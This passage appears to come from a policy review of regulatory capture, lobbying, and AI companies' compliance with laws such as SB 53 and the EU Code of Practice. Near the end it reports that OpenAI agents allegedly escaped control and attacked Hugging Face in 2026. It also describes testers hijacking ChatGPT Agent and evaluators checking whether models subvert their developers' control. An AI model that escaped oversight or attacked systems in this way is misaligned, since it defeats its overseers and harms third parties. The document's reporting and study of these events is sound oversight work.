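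Interviews can bring out explanations that documents leave out. When Wei and colleagues asked why a company might support regulation, one interviewee thought that some companies sincerely wanted to protect the public. Another suspected that companies saw a political advantage in supporting it when a competitor was behaving badly. A third thought that large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, so that only their competitors would have to spend more. All three explanations are plausible, and a researcher might not have thought of the third without asking. But a researcher would need to see what the companies said to each other and to officials at the time to choose between them.

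Interviewees can also describe only what they know. Many of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed admitted that they knew little about how product teams made final decisions. Interviews with FAA staff before the 737 MAX crashes would have missed the concerns about MCAS that never left Boeing.

Confidentiality is another problem. Wei and colleagues identified their interviewees only by broad job descriptions, and Ahlawat and colleagues did not say which interviewee worked for which company. Interviewees need this protection, especially if their jobs are insecure (several members of the ethics teams lost theirs before or after the interviews). But it prevents readers from checking a story against the company's records or asking someone else who was in the room. Employees and officials also have their own duties of confidentiality, so the people who know most about a current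 negotiation are often especially restricted in what they can say about it.

The four studies described in detail here include almost no serving officials. Wei and colleagues spoke to one congressional staffer, and the policymakers on Ojanen and colleagues' panel answered a questionnaire about the future of AI policy. Neither source shows how an official decides whether to believe what a company says about its own model.

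## Lobbying records, public comments and press reports on AI rule-making

Interviewees have to remember what companies and officials did, sometimes years later. Rule-making also leaves documents from the time, including comments on draft rules, lobbying disclosures, letters to governors and news stories, and researchers have begun to count what is in them.

### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in news stories. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss articles they had come across. They also read research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. From this they listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, private meetings and bribery, but also hyping a technology, sponsoring events and disregarding existing laws. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms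 in 100 articles.

The researchers picked 25 articles at random from 100 that they had shared with each other in a private forum. For the other 75, they searched Google News for stories on AI policy from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which covered the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. From the 24,629 results, they kept only Reuters stories, filtered the headlines by keyword, removed irrelevant stories and sampled 75 of the 181 that remained. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles as published around these events, but the researchers selected only the Reuters stories that way.

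Two researchers read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. They marked exactly the same ones in 21 articles, agreed on at least one in another 44, and agreed on none in 35. They then discussed each disagreement and kept only the labels that both accepted. For example, one of them had labelled a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the German government. They decided that this label should cover only explicit threats, so they removed it from that article. Such discussion can correct mistakes, but because the two researchers disagreed so often at first, another team might well get a different total from the same articles.

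The total also depends heavily on who chose the articles, so it doesn't measure how common lobbying is. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers had shared with each other, but in only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

Collecting more articles would not solve the problem, because a researcher calculating how often capture happens would need to know how many decisions companies could have influenced. Newspapers don't report most of those decisions. A company may quietly get a clause removed without any press coverage, while a noisy campaign that fails can lead to dozens of stories. One of the headline keywords was also "antitrust", which favours stories about companies accused of breaking competition law, so it is unsurprising that "elusion of law" was the most common category apart from attempts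 to shape public debate.

Press reports are also weak evidence of what companies achieved. In 49 of the articles, the researchers found an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation. When officials repeated such arguments, the researchers could code this as "government adopting industry framing". But an official may have believed the argument before any company made it, and the argument may sometimes be true. Such a case is a reason to investigate, but it falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof.

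Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they measure neither the extent of capture nor its causes. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but 249 labels in 100 articles can't establish that. Their list is more useful as a guide to what researchers should look for.

### What companies put in writing

Public comments are better suited to counting, because American agencies usually publish them, so a researcher can collect nearly all of them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used them to test Wagner's idea of information capture, in which companies flood an agency with technical material. Dickinson expects the industry's information advantage to make capture especially likely in AI.

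Tran and colleagues began with 208 federal notices and kept 40 that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The notices came from ten agencies, included requests for information and proposed rules, and had drawn 13,698 comments. They removed 10,452 comments that were shorter than two pages. Individuals had written 8,327 of these, and most of the rest were form letters. The researchers also removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns, files without readable text, and attached reports and articles. This left 2,664 comments, including 709 from businesses.

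A language model then extracted the citations. Tran and colleagues checked its output against about 100 comments they had marked by hand. The model found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, depending on their form, and about a fifth of what it returned was wrong. Such errors would distort the comparison only if the model handled some groups' comments better than others'.

Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length from each group. The last column of the table applies their ratios to a business comment of typical length, which would contain about four citations.

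| Commenter | Citations compared with businesses | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses did not cite their own material unusually often. More than half of all the organisations cited themselves at least once, and only 38 of them, from four of the six groups, accounted for 55 percent of self-citations.

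This counts against the claim that AI companies capture agencies through public comments. If they were trying to overwhelm officials with studies, their comments should contain more studies than a university's. But the method compares comments at equal length, so it can't test the part of Wagner's theory that concerns sheer volume. A company would also put a thousand-page report in the attachments that Tran and colleagues excluded, although only 165 submissions had more than one file. And a company can fill a comment with technical claims about its own unreleased model without citing anything.

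The "business" group includes every kind of firm, so its averages may not describe OpenAI or Google. Some companies may leave arguments backed by sources to their trade associations, which cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses did.

Tran and colleagues go too far in calling civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the choices open to policymakers, on the grounds that these groups cite many kinds of source. An advocacy group can cite a court case, a government report and ten studies in favour of a single policy, and the data don't record what any comment recommended.

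The comments can't show what companies said to officials in private. A company that can telephone a senior official has less need to write a careful comment, so a thin comment might be a sign of good access. The comments also don't show what agencies did with the evidence. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court.

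### The EU Code of Practice, from draft to final text

A stronger test of influence compares what companies asked for with what the text said before and after they asked. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows a rough version of this test, because the European Commission published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text in July 2025.

Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code, and nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners, could comment on it. But companies that develop general-purpose models had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, while other participants mainly sent written comments and asked questions in large online meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, called this privileged access.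 The AI Office had good reason to consult the companies closely, because they would have to carry out the measures, but it could also have held workshops for the people the measures were meant to protect.

In February 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the planned requirements unworkable. His counterpart at Google, Kent Walker, objected to the copyright rules and to mandatory outside testing.

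The early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks they could consider. Birhane and colleagues, citing a commentary in Tech Policy Press, write that the Code was "diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights became optional. The final text names four risks that every such provider must assess: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also requires providers to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but gives them much more say over which of these count.

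Despite Google's opposition, the final Code calls for outside evaluators to test the most advanced models. A provider can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators.

Regulatory capture could explain the change on discrimination, but the experts may instead have decided that the Act's separate rules for uses such as recruitment would deal with discrimination better. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need the companies' written comments on the second draft and a record of what they said in the workshops.

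Google complained about the Code but signed it. Meta refused to sign, and Kaplan defended the refusal by saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The companies did not all want the same thing from the Code, even if they captured it.

### Who backed and who opposed the American bills

Disagreements among the companies are even clearer in the United States. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, also opposed the bill and wanted exceptions for open-source models. Anthropic asked for amendments and got many of them. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that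 the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU Code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Another California bill, SB 813, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a private body certified them, much as Ball proposes. Its chief promoter was a non-profit called Fathom, not a frontier company.

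Companies also disagreed over whether federal law should override state law (pre-emption). OpenAI and Google asked the White House for pre-emption in March 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned in its submission of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ban in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump pursued some of the same aims by executive order.

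The House's ban failed despite support from very rich companies, which makes it hard to argue that the industry simply gets the laws it wants. But SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, and the companies' opposition may have helped weaken it. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is also open to more than one reading. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law would burden it less than it would a competitor without one, though that doesn't make its support insincere.

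### Lobbying, election money and job moves

The number of companies lobbying on AI in the United States more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, according to press reporting cited by Yew and Judge. OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta disclosed more than $24 million in 2024, but that covers everything it lobbied on, including privacy and competition law. The forms list the subjects but do not break down spending by subject, so nobody can use them to calculate how much Meta spent on AI.

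Money for the 2026 elections is easier to connect with AI, because some donors set up super PACs specifically to influence AI policy. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give directly to federal candidates. Birhane and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. They describe a single joint group, but Meta set up its own. The group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, Leading the Future, announced more than $100 million in August 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing organisation that supports AI safeguards.

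These are pledges and gifts, and reports to the Federal Election Commission show what super PACs actually spent. Accounts of older donations also need checking. Birhane and colleagues write that Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple each gave $1 million to Trump's campaign, but the money went to his inauguration, and Apple's share came from its chief executive, Tim Cook. Elon Musk gave far more, $250 million, to groups supporting Trump, but he also owns companies that make cars and rockets, so AI policy may not have been his main reason.

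Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of the revolving door in the 100 articles, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four cases, an official still held a stake in a company while in office. Official records can add detail that news stories lack. In 2025 the committee that vetted jobs for former British ministers allowed Rishi Sunak to advise Microsoft and Anthropic, on condition that he did not lobby the government for them until two years after leaving office. As prime minister, he had founded the institute that tests Anthropic's models. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute's American counterpart, joined Anthropic in 2025.

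Such moves show that there is an opportunity for influence, but unlike with patent examiners, researchers have no list of decisions by Sunak or Kelly to compare.

### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge think companies can also influence law through the technology they build and the research they pay for. They borrow the idea from the law professor Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how the makers of file-sharing programs designed their software so that copyright law was hard to apply to it. Wu called this avoidance and distinguished it from efforts to change the law, which mainly involve lobbying.

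Yew and Judge find both in AI. Synthetic data, which a computer generates to replace or supplement real records, is an example of avoidance. Companies promote it as good for privacy, but it may also let them argue that privacy law does not apply because they are not using anyone's personal data. Yew and Judge want policymakers to notice that such a technology can reduce a company's legal obligations even when it does protect people.

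Their main example of changing the law is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. But when a legislature proposes binding rules, the companies say the science of testing is still "nascent". OpenAI used the word in a 2023 submission to the US government, and Amodei used it in his letter on SB 1047 as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and companies then pay for more research, which makes the voluntary tests look more scientific while legislation is delayed.

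The best objection is that the companies may be right. A legislature that wrote a particular test into law in 2023 could have been stuck with a bad one, and a test can be useful to a company before it is good enough to decide a court case. Amodei's letter is also awkward evidence for Yew and Judge, because in it he told Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm. The voluntary frameworks did not prevent legislation for long, either. California and New York made large developers publish such frameworks, and the EU Code has a similar requirement.

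Yew and Judge could answer that these laws still let companies write much of the standard they must meet. That is fair, but it doesn't show that safety work displaces binding rules, which is a stronger claim. To support that claim, they would need a case in which legislators dropped a rule because they were convinced by a company's testing that it was unnecessary.

### Competition between governments

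A company that dislikes one government's rules may be able to use another government against it. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, analyses this as competition on two levels. Governments use AI, privacy and intellectual-property law to promote their national interests, and companies act strategically within that competition and sometimes try to capture the rules. If rules differ between countries, companies can move their activities to more lenient countries (regulatory arbitrage), but a company that sells everywhere has to comply with many systems at once. Lancieri expects this trade-off to push countries with similar interests towards common rules, while their rivalries push them towards different ones.

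Companies can exploit competition between governments by threatening to leave. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Companies can also warn a government that its rivals will overtake it, as OpenAI did by pointing to the Chinese Communist Party.

One objection is that the threat to leave is often empty. The EU is too large and rich a market for most companies to give up, and OpenAI stayed and signed the Code. In the United States, the companies that asked for pre-emption wanted one set of rules in place of many, which does not suggest that they profit from the differences. But a threat can succeed without being carried out if legislators believe it and soften a draft. OpenAI's request that California accept the EU Code, which it had already signed, in place of the state's own rules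 also shows how a company can make use of several jurisdictions without leaving any of them.

Abiri attacks the warning about rivals more directly. He points out that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so any lead a country gains by giving up safety rules soon disappears. A supporter of deregulation could draw the opposite conclusion, since a country that is barely ahead has more to fear from slowing down. The figures alone can't settle the disagreement because they don't show how much any particular safety rule would slow a company down.

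## Whether AI companies keep to the law and to their own promises

A company that fails to change a bill before it passes may still write some of the rules it must follow afterwards. California's SB 53 makes each large frontier developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including outside testing and the protection of unreleased models from theft.

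The law lets each company decide at what point a model becomes dangerous and which safeguards should follow. A company that departs from its own choices can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

If one company promises to have outsiders test every new model before release, another promises only to consider it, and both skip the tests, only the first has broken the law. A careful lawyer therefore has a reason to remove precise promises from a company's framework, although a vague framework may embarrass the company when critics compare it with those of its competitors.

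The company may also rewrite the framework without official approval, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a July 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. The enacted law does not require these audits, and late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

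The EU's Code of Practice uses the same mechanism with closer supervision. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework, define measurable levels of risk and decide which levels they will accept. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy and record how and why they change it. The Office can therefore question a weak framework before anything goes wrong. California, by contrast, lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

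Writing laws this way keeps legislators from locking a bad test into a statute. But in *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue from legal analysis that giving companies so much discretion, along with a part in setting standards, could weaken the EU's limits on AI agents. In California, a dispute over one company's framework began within weeks.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

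OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework required extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

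The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about what triggered the safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project thought a "high" cybersecurity rating was enough. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model.

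Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model was autonomous enough. OpenAI had no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

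OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But that doesn't settle what the framework required on the day of release. If OpenAI no longer thought the safeguards were necessary, it could have amended the framework and published its reasons. A court might have to decide whether the explanation in the safety report clarified the old rule or changed it.

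SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. On the Midas Project's reading, an honest mistake might excuse OpenAI's statements about the release but not the release itself. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for unclear frameworks, though it tells courts to interpret the law liberally to further its purposes.

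Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for the penalty. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later Bonta, who was still assembling his staff when the first dispute arose, said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

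Meanwhile, OpenAI had acted on its own interpretation, and nobody with the power to overrule it had publicly done so. This resembles the early stage of legal endogeneity, though an attorney general who declines to comment has not adopted the company's view.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face that July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered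 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reports in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is far below SB 53's maximum, but the older laws can cover careless conduct whether or not a company has promised to avoid it. More plaintiffs can also sue under them. The same month, four advocacy groups brought their own unfair competition case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, seeking a court order (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

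### Scoring companies against their promises

Outside researchers can compare a company's promises with what it publishes, as Wang, Huang and colleagues did in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They studied sixteen companies that had made eight commitments to the Biden administration, beginning in July 2023, on matters such as safety testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. They scored the companies against a detailed rubric based on these commitments, giving credit for behaviour they had publicly disclosed.

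OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The study measured disclosure, so a company that scored zero for protecting its weights may still guard them well and publish nothing about it, partly because a description of its defences could help a thief. A company can also earn credit for a policy that its staff ignore. OpenAI's top score is therefore consistent with its loss of control over hundreds of agents a year later.

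*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises that 12 companies make in their safety frameworks. It used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the 12 on every criterion.

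| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The benchmark is demanding, and one of the evaluators, Siméon Campos, had led the earlier work it came from. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The last column is partial evidence against the complaint that they expected too much, because it counts only practices that some AI company had already put in writing. The gap is widest in governance, even though companies could borrow from other industries there without waiting for new science. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

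For SB 53, the wording of the companies' frameworks matters more than their scores. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. An attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had failed to consider such a step. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own practices than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

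This study is an even less direct measure of conduct than the White House one, since a company could write a perfect framework and then disregard it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as that they checked whether commitments were present more than how good they were, and that scoring requires subjective judgement. They published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can contest any score.

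Even with published reasons, readers can't tell whether a different scorer would reach the same result unless a second team scores the documents without seeing the first team's marks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI and describes the companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest design of the six. The paper's ratings need this check even more, because Rost made all of them alone. He calls independent raters the most important next step.

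### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic soon replaced the document on which its top score was based. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

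Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. The new policy therefore separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

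Critics saw the loss of a fixed stopping point as the main danger. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told *TIME* that risk might now rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Stelling and colleagues had already warned about companies that measure their risks against their competitors'. If each company goes ahead because another is close behind, they can all lower their standards while truthfully saying they are no worse than the rest.

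Anthropic's argument about a lone pause is plausible, and it supports a rule that binds every company. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. Its promise to pause would only have been tested when pausing would hurt its business, and it withdrew the promise as competition increased that harm. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

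SB 53 would not have prevented the change. Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with that law and treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, the company could have removed it by publishing the new text with a justification. Stelling and colleagues want companies to explain their revisions so that outsiders can tell whether a company has adapted sensibly or weakened its standard. Anthropic did explain this revision, but readers still disagree about whether it weakened the standard.

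### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

The best measurements of compliance with an AI law concern New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The law covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, and they must post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

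For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool counts and doesn't have to publish its decision. A missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which.

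Those counts are now old, but a later audit suggests that narrow wording was not the only problem. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

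The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The fact that there were only two complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, because a rejected applicant who never received a notice has no reason to suspect that software screened her out. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore learn least about the employers that hide their use of it.

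Frontier AI companies can't avoid notice as easily, because there are few of them and SB 53 identifies them by their revenue and the computing power they use. Anyone can check whether they have posted a framework, and a count like the one in New York would probably find that nearly all had, but it would not show whether they followed it. The comptroller's method is more useful here, because an outside auditor with access to the files could recheck a sample of a regulator's cases to see what it had missed.

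### Lawful ways round the EU AI Act

A New York employer can escape the audit rule by giving its software slightly less weight than another criterion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looks for similar loopholes in the EU AI Act. It uses the term "avoision" for conduct between ordinary avoidance and illegal evasion. Its taxonomy includes only tactics that comply with the letter of the Act, work against the Act's purpose and save the company money.

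Some tactics keep a product outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so a company might add a human who formally makes each decision and argue that the software only gives advice. People tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so the risk may hardly change. Yew and colleagues compare this with seed producers who responded to EU rules on genetic modification by altering crops with radiation and chemicals, methods the rules did not cover.

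Companies can also use the Act's exemptions, such as those for open-source models and scientific research. Japan used a research exemption from international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. A company that can't avoid the Act may still be able to move its product into a category with lighter duties. Chrysler did something similar when it designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

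These examples show that firms in other industries have behaved this way. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of AI companies doing so, because the Act was still new, and they treat the tactics in their paper as hypotheses. It is also hard for outsiders to tell why a company made a change, since it may add a human reviewer because it wants better decisions. A researcher would need to know when the company made the change and what its staff wrote about it.

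The incentives may differ for frontier companies. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which is a serious expense for a small firm but trivial for Google. A frontier company has more to gain by avoiding a delayed release. It also has less use for a human reviewer, because many of its duties under the Act apply to the model regardless of how customers use it.

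SB 53 blocks some obvious ways of staying under its thresholds. A developer can't do so by splitting up its computing power or its revenue, because the law counts later fine-tuning along with the original training and includes the revenue of affiliated companies. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to others, but for a model it uses only internally, it need only send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Those summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

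## Testing agreements, government contracts and pressure on companies

California's law lets officials read a company's summary of its own tests but not run tests themselves. To run tests, a government needs access to the model, preferably before its public release. The British and American governments get this access mainly by asking companies for it.

### How the testing institutes get a model

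Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor CAISI has a statutory power to demand a model. In August 2024 the American institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and said it would receive major new models before and after their release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. A company can therefore refuse or delay. In 2025 Google gave the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, and although Members of Parliament complained, nobody could fine the company for the delay.

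The EU's AI Office has more formal power. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can run its own evaluation of a general-purpose model and require access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

A willing company can give government testers extensive access. In May 2025 the British institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, because bans would have slowed the testers. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August, and the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

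CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and about half the time they could take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

All of this comes from OpenAI. Its admission that outsiders broke into its product is believable, because a company has little reason to invent such a failure. I would be more careful with its statement that the British institute thought the safeguards had become much stronger, since OpenAI chose which of the institute's views to pass on. OpenAI also doesn't mention any finding that delayed a release.

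Companies also decide much of what the public learns about test results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. It reports their findings "where possible and relevant", using its own judgment of what is relevant. The institutes publish some results themselves, but they have to leave out details that would help an attacker. They also need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model, which may lead them to soften their criticism.

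The two institutes work only at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's regulatory pyramid, so they have no stronger measure to use if a company disagrees with them about a flaw.

### Evaluators inside the companies

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they wrote that these agents' judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The public got an outside account of the attack that acknowledged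 its weaknesses, but checking it would require OpenAI's records and more than six days.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised a more lasting arrangement in which outside evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have since named evaluators.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting company. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, and Accenture does not meet that standard. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

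OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on announcements by Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), and on reporting by Mother Jones and ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six staff for four months. OpenAI selects the employees they can speak to and can withhold information for security and other reasons |
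| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, unpaid. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

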